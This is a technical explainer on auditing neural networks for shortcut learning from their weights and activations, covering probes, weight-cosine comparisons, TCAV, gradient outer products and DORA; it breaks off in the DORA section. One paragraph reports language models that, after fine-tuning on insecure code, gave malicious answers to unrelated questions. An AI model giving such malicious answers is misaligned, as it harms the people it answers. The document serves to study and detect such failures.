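# Auditing for shortcut learning from weights and activations without held-out test data

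## What the audit must decide, and what data it may use

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets its training examples right by using something that only happened to accompany the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, image classifiers that recognise cows on pasture miss them on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from clues such as a metal token visible on the scan, and to guess based on how common pneumonia was there.

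An audit for shortcuts aims to determine which rule a particular trained model follows. The standard method is to test the model on examples where the shortcut feature and the label no longer occur together, such as cows on beaches instead of grass. Without such examples, the auditor has only the model's weights and activations and whatever other data are available. How much the audit can establish depends heavily on those data, and descriptions of internal methods are not always clear about how much data the methods use.

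### One set of labels, several rules

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) provide a simple running example in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They took Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender, and kept only the biographies of male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1. They then trained a classifier on these biographies to tell the two professions apart. Profession is the *intended concept*, the property the classifier's makers want it to use. Gender is a *cue*, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but that nobody wants the classifier to use. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that relies on a cue instead of, or in addition to, the intended concept.

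"Profession" and "gender" fit these labels equally well, and so do at least two other rules. The training data cover only two of the four combinations of profession and gender, so any rule that assigns 0 to male professors and 1 to female nurses is perfect on the training set, regardless of how it labels female professors and male nurses.

| Rule | Male professor | Female nurse | Female professor | Male nurse |
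|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gender | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only for women who are nurses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for anyone who is a woman or a nurse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Biographies in the two left-hand columns are *ambiguous data*, on which cue and concept give the same answer. Those on the right are *disambiguating examples*. Training minimises the average error on the ambiguous data, which is zero in every row, so the network's design, its starting point and the training procedure determine which row results. Marks and colleagues' classifier relied mostly on gender.

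On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of profession and gender, the gender rule predicts profession correctly half the time, and the two mixed rules do so three quarters of the time. All three rules misclassify everyone in at least one of these groups. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst.

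The usual safeguard in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the data before training and test on it afterwards. This can't reveal the shortcut here, because the part set aside also contains only male professors and female nurses. The gender rule scores 100 percent on it, however large the sample. Even if one biography in a hundred broke the pattern, the rule would still score 99 percent, and the 1 percent error would look like ordinary noise.

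Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with pictures. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance once the positions varied, because it had learned location. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the original layout, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures from the same source could have distinguished these rules. The data also don't determine which rule is the intended one, so people have to supply that for the audit.

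The same structure appears in current language models during *fine-tuning*, the further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code and found that they then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) analyse this as shortcut learning in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. The instructions used to generate the dataset asked for vulnerabilities hidden as a malicious programmer would hide them, so every example combined the task (insecure code) with a persona (malice), and training could not separate the two. Their best evidence is a control run by Betley's group, in which fine-tuning on the same insecure code in an educational framing did not produce the malicious answers. Testing the models on more code from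 the original dataset would not have revealed the problem.

### What there is to inspect

A neural network is a series of *layers*, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they are the same for every input. A *unit* is a single neuron or channel, and its *activation* is the number it produces for a given input. An auditor can read the weights from a file. To get activations, the auditor must run the network on inputs, which requires a source of data.

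The biography classifier sits on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million weights. The language model turns a biography into a list of activations, *z*, and a final linear layer turns *z* into one score per class. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), a study of shortcuts in medical imaging, writes this step as

ℓ = *Wz* + *b*

where *W* has one row of weights for each class and *b* adds a constant for each. The scores ℓ are the *logits*, and a standard function, the softmax, converts them to probabilities. With two classes only the difference between the logits counts. Apart from the constant, that difference is *a*·*z*, where *a* is the "nurse" row minus the "professor" row. A weighted combination of units such as *a* is a *direction*, and much of what follows in an audit consists of asking what a direction stands for.

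A simplified model shows what the training data leave open. Let *g* be +1 for women and −1 for men, and *p* be +1 for nurses and −1 for professors. Suppose the language model represents the two properties in its activations along directions *u* and *v*, so that *z* = *gu* + *pv* plus some noise, and ignore the constant. In the training set *g* and *p* are always equal, so apart from the noise every example is either *u* + *v* or its negative, and training can only make *a*·(*u* + *v*) large. For a female professor, *g* is +1 and *p* is −1, so the score is *a*·*u* − *a*·*v*, and the classifier calls her a nurse exactly when *a*·*u* is greater than *a*·*v*. The audit must therefore compare *a*·*u* with *a*·*v*, but the training data constrain only their sum. If training ends with *a* proportional to *u* + *v*, as it does for the simplest linear classifiers, her score is proportional to |*u*|²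 − |*v*|², so the classifier follows whichever property has the longer vector in the activations.

The weights file contains *a* but doesn't identify *u* and *v*, so the auditor needs other data to find them. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that the auditor trains on a frozen network's activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. Probes for gender and profession would find roughly the right directions if trained on texts in which the two vary independently. The method fails with only the ambiguous biographies, because the two probes would receive identical labels and would therefore be the same.

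A property is *encoded* if a probe can read it from the activations, and *used* if changing it there changes the output. Even a good probe shows only that a property is encoded. In the simplified model, *u* can be large while *a*·*u* is zero. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* gives a real example of strong encoding. The study trained a network to recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows, froze it, and then trained a probe that correctly named the make of scanner in 76.8 percent of test images, though nobody had trained the network to identify scanners. To test whether the network also used the scanner information, the study compares weights.

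In the biography example, training adjusted only the final layer, which keeps the shortcut in one place, but most fine-tuning changes every layer. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained image classifiers of four designs on clean pictures and on pictures with an added cue, such as a faint digit in the corner that matched the class. They trained some blocks of layers on pictures with the cue and the rest on clean pictures, then measured errors on clean test images. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early layers contributed mainly by encoding the cue, and later layers by losing features that predict the class on clean images. An audit of only the final layer can therefore miss part of the damage, because that layer cannot use information that earlier layers have discarded.

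### Equal accuracy, different rules

This is urgent because training does not always settle on the same rule. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the ordinary test examples in MNLI's development set, which were not used in training.

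McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a diagnostic set of sentence pairs on which rules of thumb that work on MNLI fail. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". On pairs like this, where the words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent across the runs, with a mean of 28 percent; guessing would give 50. When the second sentence only swapped the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

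| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, shared words without implication | 5% | 55% |
| The part of these with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |

Accuracy did not vary this much between runs on every kind of example. On pairs like the one about the doctor and the actor, where the answer depends on a passive verb, no run got more than 4 percent right. In the two other families of HANS examples that contradict a rule of thumb, mean accuracy was 5 and 13 percent. So the random seed affects whether a run learns some shortcuts, but nearly every run learns others.

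D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors *f* with about the same expected error on the training distribution. They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the cue carries real information and the best predictor on ordinary data has to use it. Their example is the surgical ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they already suspect. A structural failure should recur each time the model is retrained, whereas an underspecified procedure may return a good model on one run and a bad one on the next.

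One experiment by D'Amour and colleagues resembles the biographies case. They pretrained a larger BERT five times, fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely each model's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in the profession mentioned. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent on the task, but their correlation with the employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The rank correlation between accuracy and this reliance on gender was 0.08, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so picking the most accurate model would have been close to picking at random with respect to gender reliance. They also repeated the MNLI and HANS comparison and again found a large spread, this time across pretraining seeds as well as fine-tuning seeds.

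These models are old and small, and a more capable model may well start with a stronger bias toward the rule people intend. But the labels still do not determine which rule that is, and an auditor who has only test scores cannot check whether the model learned it.

### Telling apart classifiers that behave identically

The 100 BERT runs differed slightly on ordinary data, with pairs agreeing on an average of 93.1 percent of the MNLI examples. Samuel Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, has described a version of the auditor's problem without even these small differences, which he calls *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*.

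Let *D* be the distribution of examples (*x*, *y*) for some task, which a description in ordinary language fixes ("say whether this person is a professor or a nurse"). Let *D*ₐ be an ambiguous part of *D*. There are two classifiers, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and on the ambiguous part they behave identically:

*C*₁(*x*) = *C*₂(*x*) for every *x* from *D*ₐ

One of the two classifiers is more accurate on *D* as a whole because it performs the intended task, at least approximately, while the other performs a different, perhaps closely related, task. The auditor receives both classifiers and samples from *D*ₐ, may look at the activations, and must decide which classifier is more accurate on *D*. The auditor is not allowed any labelled examples on which the two disagree.

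Marks distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the *hard* version, the auditor has no task data from outside *D*ₐ, and so has no inputs on which the classifiers disagree. In the *relaxed* version, the auditor has such inputs but not their labels.

Outputs on *D*ₐ look the same whichever classifier is the good one, so an auditor who sees only those outputs can do no better than guess. To identify the good classifier, the auditor needs to find a difference in how the two compute and judge that difference using the task description. The description is necessary because nothing inside a network marks gender as the wrong thing to use for this job.

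For the biographies, the relaxed version would give the auditor texts about female professors and male nurses without profession labels. This is hardly a problem, because anyone could read the texts and add the labels. The relaxed version is a serious problem when people cannot supply the labels themselves, as in distinguishing what is true from what people believe. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version because he doubts that auditors will always have enough of the revealing inputs. An auditor who already suspects gender can create some by changing "she" to "he", but *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* points out that it is much harder to make the same ultrasound image look as if another scanner had taken it.

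Real audits are harder than the formal problem. The auditor usually has only one classifier, with no benign twin to compare it with, and must decide whether its rule is acceptable. That rule may well be a mixture like those in the lower rows of the first table.

### How much data the methods take

Most methods described as data-free still use some data. The term usually means only that the method needs no disambiguating labels.

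Two approaches come close to working from weights alone. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and extract the dominant direction of the change. They show that this direction is the cue's, assuming that the cue pushes the weights the same way in every training example, that the task is varied, and that the cue's push is much stronger than the task's. These assumptions take the place of data, and the guarantee doesn't hold where they fail. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) generate artificial images that excite each unit of a network as strongly as possible, then look for units whose images set them apart from the rest. They reasonably call this data-agnostic, though they also describe a variant that picks the images from a real dataset. With either approach, somebody still has to judge whether what it finds is a cue.

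Other methods that start from the weights use more data than their titles suggest. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) finds cues in image models by comparing the strength of the connections between internal concepts with how often those concepts are active together, which can only be measured with images. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, can name a learned cue even when the data contains no counterexample, but they use the training set, the validation set, the class names, a list of phrases extracted from the data, and an embedding model that places phrases and inputs in a common space.

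*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* requires activations from the training set and a label for the suspected cue on each image. It also requires some images in which the cue does not appear with its usual class, for the same reason that the two biography probes failed. In the paper's dataset, which was built to induce a shortcut, about three in ten images came from a scanner other than the usual one for that part of the body. An auditor who had these disambiguating examples could have measured accuracy on them directly.

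Marks and colleagues used the ambiguous biographies and a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. To interpret each feature, they read the passages on which it was most active in The Pile, a large collection of general text, and they acknowledge that this is extra unlabelled data. General text surely mentions some female professors and male nurses, so the experiment falls between the hard version and the relaxed one. Marks expects that the ambiguous biographies would have worked about as well, since a feature that responds to female pronouns does so there too. That seems likely for pronouns, but an auditor with only those biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when she is a nurse. With subtler cues, this kind of doubt would be harder to dismiss.

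Sibling models are another resource. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) sorted McCoy's BERT runs into clusters using only their weights and losses on ordinary MNLI examples. The clusters matched different rules, but the researchers needed HANS to establish which cluster followed which rule.

In the most permissive case, the audit may use labelled disambiguating examples, and it needs very few of them. Twenty biographies of female professors give the accuracy on that group with a standard error of at most 11 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a gender rule from a profession rule. Marks and colleagues note that nearly all published remedies for shortcuts assume labels of this kind. Each row of the table below adds to the data in the rows above it.

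| Data the auditor has | In the biography example | Procedures it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The classifier, with the original language model for comparison | Extracting the dominant direction of a weight change (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues); generating inputs that excite each unit (Bykov and colleagues) |
| Training data, or more from the same source | Labelled male professors and female nurses | Ranking named concepts against the class weights (Păduraru and colleagues); comparing class weights with probes for a recorded cue, if cue and label sometimes come apart (*Weight Space Correlation Analysis*); clustering sibling models, if there are any (Juneja and colleagues) |
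| Unrelated unlabelled data | General text such as The Pile | Training a sparse autoencoder and reading what its features respond to (Marks and colleagues) |
| Unlabelled target inputs | Female professors and male nurses, profession left blank | Finding inputs on which two models disagree; flagging inputs whose activations look unlike those on trusted data |
| A few labelled disambiguating examples | The same biographies with the profession filled in | Measuring worst-group accuracy; choosing between models; retraining the final layer |

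## Testing a suspected cue against the model's weights

An audit is easiest when someone already suspects a particular cue and has recorded it for each example, such as the gender of each person in the biographies or the make of scanner used for each ultrasound image. A probe can then show whether the network encodes the cue, but not whether the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

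### Networks that encode the right concept and don't use it

A model can also encode the intended concept but make too little use of it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on test images with all four combinations of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same classifier reached 94 percent, close to the 94.7 percent of one trained on balanced backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background influenced its predictions more when both were present.

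They replace only the last layer, fitting a new one by logistic regression on the frozen activations. The fit uses a small dataset in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. This raised worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, whose training data contain a few examples that break the correlation between label and cue.

| Benchmark | Cue | Worst group before | Worst group after |
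|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Kirichenko and colleagues found an exception when they trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. If the digit always matched the vehicle, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle accurately, but it could if 1 percent of the training images broke the match. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

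Retraining the last layer still requires disambiguating examples, which make up half of a balanced two-by-two dataset. Some researchers had reported gains from retraining on an unbalanced sample, but Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced those gains mainly to better group balance in the retraining data. They found no improvement when the balance was the same as in training.

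The Waterbirds result means that an auditor can't rule out a shortcut by probing for the intended concept, because the classifier that scored 38.4 percent would have passed that test. The result also suggests that much of a shortcut can be in the weights of the last layer, which an auditor can read.

### Comparing the task head with a cue head

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* does this directly. A *head* is a final linear layer, and the method compares the network's own head with one trained to predict the cue:

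1. Freeze the network, record the activations *z* for the training images, and train a new linear head to predict the cue from *z*.
2. Find the main components of the activations, meaning the directions along which they vary most. Keep enough to cover 99 percent of the variance, and at least 50. Project the weights of both heads onto these components.
3. For each class *i* of the task and each value *j* of the cue, compute the cosine between the projected weight vectors *w*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ:

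   cos(*i*, *j*) = *w*ᵢ·*m*ⱼ / (|*w*ᵢ| |*m*ⱼ|)

4. Compare these cosines with a *null distribution*, the values to expect when two tasks have nothing to do with each other.

The projection removes directions in which the data hardly vary, and weights along these directions have little effect on any output. The cosines varied a lot between training runs with fewer than about 50 components, and were slightly lower with all 2,048 dimensions.

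The main experiment used the fetal ultrasound network described earlier, which distinguishes head, abdomen, femur and thorax. The output head that predicts the scanner reached an AUROC of 91.4. AUROC measures how well a classifier's scores rank positive examples above negative ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Yet the cosines between the anatomy weights and the scanner weights were consistently low. The researchers then trained a second network to predict anatomy, scanner and other attributes together. Its scanner AUROC was 99.7, and the cosines were still low.

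To check that the method can detect a shortcut, they made two smaller datasets. One had 300 images for every pairing of anatomy and scanner, and the cosines stayed within the null distribution. In the other, most images of each body part came from one scanner. The cosines rose for the network trained on anatomy alone, and more for the one trained on everything together.

A high cosine means little if the cue head is inaccurate. In a network that predicts premature birth from images of the cervix, the birth-weight head had an accuracy of only 21.4 percent. The researchers rightly call its high cosine with the prediction meaningless, even though a link between birth weight and premature birth sounds medically sensible.

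The null distribution is a weaker part of the method. The researchers built it from the heads of separately trained networks, one for each attribute. The 17th unit of one network need not correspond to the 17th unit of another, so the cosines between their heads could cluster around zero even for closely related attributes. A fairer comparison would use heads trained on the audited network's own activations, with shuffled labels or for attributes unrelated to the task. As a rough guide, the cosine between two random directions in 50 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14.

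### When cue and label always go together

A small example shows how much the result depends on the data behind the cue head. In the simplified biography classifier, *g* stood for gender (+1 for women) and *p* for profession (+1 for nurses). Suppose the last layer receives only two activations, one for gender and one for profession. In network A gender is the stronger signal, and in network B profession is:

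A: *z* = (3*g*, *p*)  B: *z* = (*g*, 3*p*)

Each activation also has independent noise with variance 1. Fitting a task head by least squares to the ambiguous biographies, where *g* = *p*, gives weights proportional to (3, 1) in A and (1, 3) in B. For a female professor, A has activations (3, −1) and a score of 9 − 1 = 8, so the gender term outweighs the profession term and A classifies her as a nurse. B has activations (1, −3) and a score of 1 − 9 = −8, so it correctly classifies her as a professor because the profession term is larger.

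Fitting a gender head to the same biographies gives the same weights, because the labels are identical. The cosine is therefore 1 in both networks, so the test flags both the good model and the bad one.

The auditor needs some biographies that break the pattern. If *r* is the correlation between *g* and *p* in the data for the gender head, and the activations are (*sg*, *tp*) plus the same noise, least squares gives gender weights proportional to

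( *s*(*t*²(1 − *r*²) + 1), *tr* )

When *r* = 1, the gender head's weights are (*s*, *t*), the same as the task head's. When *r* = 0, the second weight is zero and the gender head depends only on gender. The table uses the original task heads and varies only the data for the gender head.

| Biographies that break the pattern | Cosine in A, which follows gender | Cosine in B, which follows profession |
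|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 in 10 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.32 |

So a handful of exceptions may not be enough. The problem is worse if the auditor fits both heads to the same partly correlated data. Swapping the two activations then only swaps the two heads, which leaves their cosine unchanged. With 1 exception in 20, the cosine is 0.86 in both networks, even though the task head in B depends on profession about twelve times as strongly as on gender.

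Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove a more general version in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A probe trained to separate the genders by the widest margin will also put weight on profession if profession predicts gender on the examples nearest the boundary, even when the features for gender are enough to predict it perfectly.

The ultrasound experiment on induced bias did have exceptions, as the counts of images show.

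| | Voluson S | V830 | E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 150 | 150 | 658 |
| Head | 150 | 700 | 150 |
| Femur | 700 | 150 | 150 |
| Thorax | 700 | 150 | 150 |

No cell is empty, so identical labels can't explain the cosines there. But the cosines are weaker evidence of a shortcut than the study suggests. Femur and thorax share a scanner, so a rule that named the body part from the scanner alone could be right on at most 52 percent of these images. The network's accuracy stayed close to its level on the full dataset, 95.8 percent, so it must have relied mostly on anatomy. A rule that named the scanner from the body part would be right on 70 percent, so anatomical features would help the scanner head. The rise in the cosines could come from either head. The researchers acknowledge that a high value doesn't show the direction of the dependence, though they take the rise as confirmation that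 the model adopted the shortcut.

Sampling 150 images from each cell would have given 1,800 images with no link between anatomy and scanner. Training the scanner head on those images and leaving the anatomy head unchanged would have ruled out one of the two explanations.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in skin-cancer classifiers. They took a model trained without images that showed a microscope lens at the edge of the picture, and audited it on datasets in which the lens appeared increasingly often with melanoma. The score of an ordinary linear probe for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 percent of the total importance shared among all the concepts. The model had not changed, so the increase came entirely from the audit data.

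The researchers' method, ICON, estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each recorded concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the label. By this estimate, the lens explained less than 1 percent of the variance in the last two layers of the clean model, but up to 43 percent in the final layer of models trained with the lens as a cue. On brain scans, ICON pointed to sex as the cue behind a classifier for binge drinking. When the researchers retrained the classifier on data balanced by sex, its accuracy fell from 60.0 to 53.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

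ICON needs a few hundred examples labeled with the concepts, and it can't separate concepts that always occur together. When two concepts share variance, it assigns that variance to whichever contributes more, a convention meant to reduce false alarms. Gender and profession are perfectly correlated in the ambiguous biographies, so the result there would depend only on this convention.

### What a low cosine leaves open

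Even if the cue head comes from well-balanced data and its cosine with the task head is close to zero, the model may still use the cue, because an earlier layer may already have mixed it into the feature that the task head uses.

Let *a* be the anatomical evidence that an image shows a femur, and let *c* be +1 or −1 depending on the scanner. Suppose earlier layers add the two together and also pass on a separate copy of the scanner signal, so that the last layer receives

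*z* = (*a* + *c*, *c*)

The task head reads only the first activation, so its weights are (1, 0). The best scanner head reads the clean copy, so its weights are (0, 1). The cosine between the two heads' weights is exactly zero, yet changing the scanner changes the femur score every time. A real network may not be this simple, but ordinary training does not rule this out. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that shortcuts spread over many layers.

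The weights of a good cue detector don't necessarily point in the direction in which the cue moves the activations. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) attribute the difference to classifiers being trained to separate two groups, which favors weights that avoid anything that blurs the groups. Here the head doesn't use the first activation because *a* interferes. They recommend using the difference between the average activations with and without the cue, which in this example is proportional to (1, 1) and has a cosine of 0.71 with the task head. In tests with artificial cues, this difference matched the true direction better than classifier weights did in every layer they examined. The method still needs balanced data, because if the cue and label go together, the difference in averages also includes the label's effect.

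Alignment with a probe was also a poor guide to which features a language model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. They ranked the features separately by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe were not among those that most influenced the answer, and ablation confirmed the difference.

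Even probing every layer can fail to show which activations affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In their middle layers, replacing the activations at an object's position changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes at the same positions recovered the count well, but replacing the activations had no effect.

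### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which extends the comparison to earlier layers by using gradients instead of the last layer's weights. The auditor collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activations at a chosen layer. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the *concept activation vector* *v*.

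Let *f*(*x*) be the activations at that layer for an input *x*, and let *h*ₖ be the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit for class *k*. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along *v*:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*ₖ(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The TCAV score is the share of inputs from class *k* for which *S*(*x*) is positive. Because any set of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

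At the last layer, the gradient of the logit is the weight vector *w*ₖ, so *S* equals *w*ₖ·*v*, which is the cosine from the previous test multiplied by the length of *w*ₖ. At earlier layers, the gradient varies from input to input and depends on all the later layers. *S* can therefore reveal a cue that enters the decision halfway through the network, if *v* captures it.

The concept examples need no task labels and can come from anywhere, which makes it easier to find some that show the cue without its usual class. For one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. They found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in two widely used image classifiers. In their own test with captions written into the images, the scores closely followed what the networks relied on.

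A weakness of the score is that it uses only the sign of the sensitivity *S*, not its size. In the two-activation example, with *v* = (1, 0) for gender, the sensitivity is 3 in network A and 1 in network B. Both are positive for every input, so both networks get the maximum score of 1, although only A misclassifies the female professor. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and Tiomoko, 2026) shows that the score is also unstable because it jumps abruptly when the sensitivity changes from negative to positive, and replaces the jump with a smooth function. Reporting the average size of *S* alongside the score would also help.

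### What the first layer shows

The tests so far require labels or examples for a cue that someone has already named. In some networks, the first layer's weights reveal which parts of the input matter without either. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, explain why with the *average gradient outer product*. For a network *f* with a single output and training inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, this is the matrix

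*M* = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ

Each diagonal entry of *M* is the average squared effect on the output of a small change to one input, such as one pixel. For any direction *v* of length 1, *v*ᵀ*Mv* is the average of (∇*f*·*v*)², the square of TCAV's sensitivity. Unlike the TCAV score, this average keeps the size of the effect and discards the sign.

Their central claim is that training makes *W*ᵀ*W* roughly proportional to *M*, where *W* is the first layer's weight matrix. The same should hold at later layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's input. They prove this only for certain simplified training procedures, but the experiments support it. The correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97 in four tasks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. An auditor can therefore use the weights alone to estimate which pixels matter, by adding up the squared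 weights attached to each pixel and displaying the totals as an image.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found three shortcuts this way:

- They trained a network to tell trucks from planes on 1,000 photographs with a small star in the corner, gold for trucks and black for planes. The picture of the weights showed the star and little else.
- When each training image combined a photograph with a handwritten digit that also gave away the class, the weight was on the digit's pixels.
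- A network that detected lipstick in CelebA portraits with 90.79 percent accuracy had its largest weights around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by 3.66 percentage points. Doing the same with the eyes reduced it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance.

They had planted the first two cues but did not expect the third. People who wear lipstick probably tend to wear eye make-up as well.

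These were fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit has a separate weight for each pixel. The picture is readable only if the cue always appears in the same place, as eyes roughly do in centred portraits. In a biography, the word "she" can appear anywhere, so no input position corresponds to gender. *M* can still be computed at inner layers, where it gives directions that need interpreting. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists monitoring and steering AI models among the recent uses of an algorithm based on *M*.

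People also can't always recognise a cue from its location. For instance, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan using features that clinicians generally can't identify. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for such cases. It ranks the regions of an image by their importance to the suspect model and compares the ranking with those of two other models, one trained to predict the cue and one trained for the task on balanced data. A ranking that resembles the cue predictor's more than the balanced model's suggests a shortcut. The method needs cue labels and enough examples that break the usual link between cue and label to train the balanced model.

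## Finding unknown cues by what internal units respond to

An auditor who has no cue in mind can find out what the network's units or directions respond to and look for anything that should not matter for the task. A layer may have thousands of units, so an algorithm first selects a few and produces pictures of what they respond to. A person then decides whether each picture shows a cue. The methods below come from image classification, where people can make such judgements in seconds.

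### Drawing what excites a unit

*Activation maximisation* synthesises an input that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If *f*(*x*) is the unit's activation on an image *x*, the goal is

*x*\* = argmax *f*(*x*)

A program starts from random noise, computes how *f* changes with each pixel, adjusts every pixel slightly to raise *f*, and repeats this hundreds of times. This method needs the weights but no data. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) found in *Inceptionism* that it doesn't work very well by itself, but that the pictures become readable when the image must also share some statistics with photographs, such as similar values in neighbouring pixels. Later versions build the image out of waves of different frequencies and randomly shift, rotate or rescale it before each step, which removes much of the noise.

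When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for the class "dumbbell" in one of their networks, every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the training images might never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the arm was a cue, and the generated images revealed it without any test photographs. But they did not report testing whether the network failed to recognize dumbbells lying on the floor or classified bare arms as dumbbells.

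Anyone can compare an output unit's picture with its class name, but units in earlier layers have no names, so someone would have to look through all their pictures without knowing what to expect.

### Odd units as suspects

DORA, the method of Bykov and colleagues, shortens the list by looking for units that are unlike the rest of their layer:

1. For each of the *k* units in a layer, usually a late one, generate a few images that excite it. Three to five were enough in their experiments.
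2. Run the images for unit *i* through the network and record the average activation of every unit in the layer. This gives a list of *k* numbers, *r*ᵢ.
3. Compute the *Extreme-Activation distance* between every two units from the angle between their lists:

   *d*(*i*, *j*) = √( (1 − cos(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)) / 2 )

4. Apply an outlier-detection algorithm to the distances and flag the most isolated units.
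5. Look at the images for the flagged units and judge whether they show a cue.

The distance is 0 if the layer responds to both units' images in the same pattern, and about 0.71 if the patterns are at right angles. A pairwise variant keeps only the entries for units *i* and *j* in each list.

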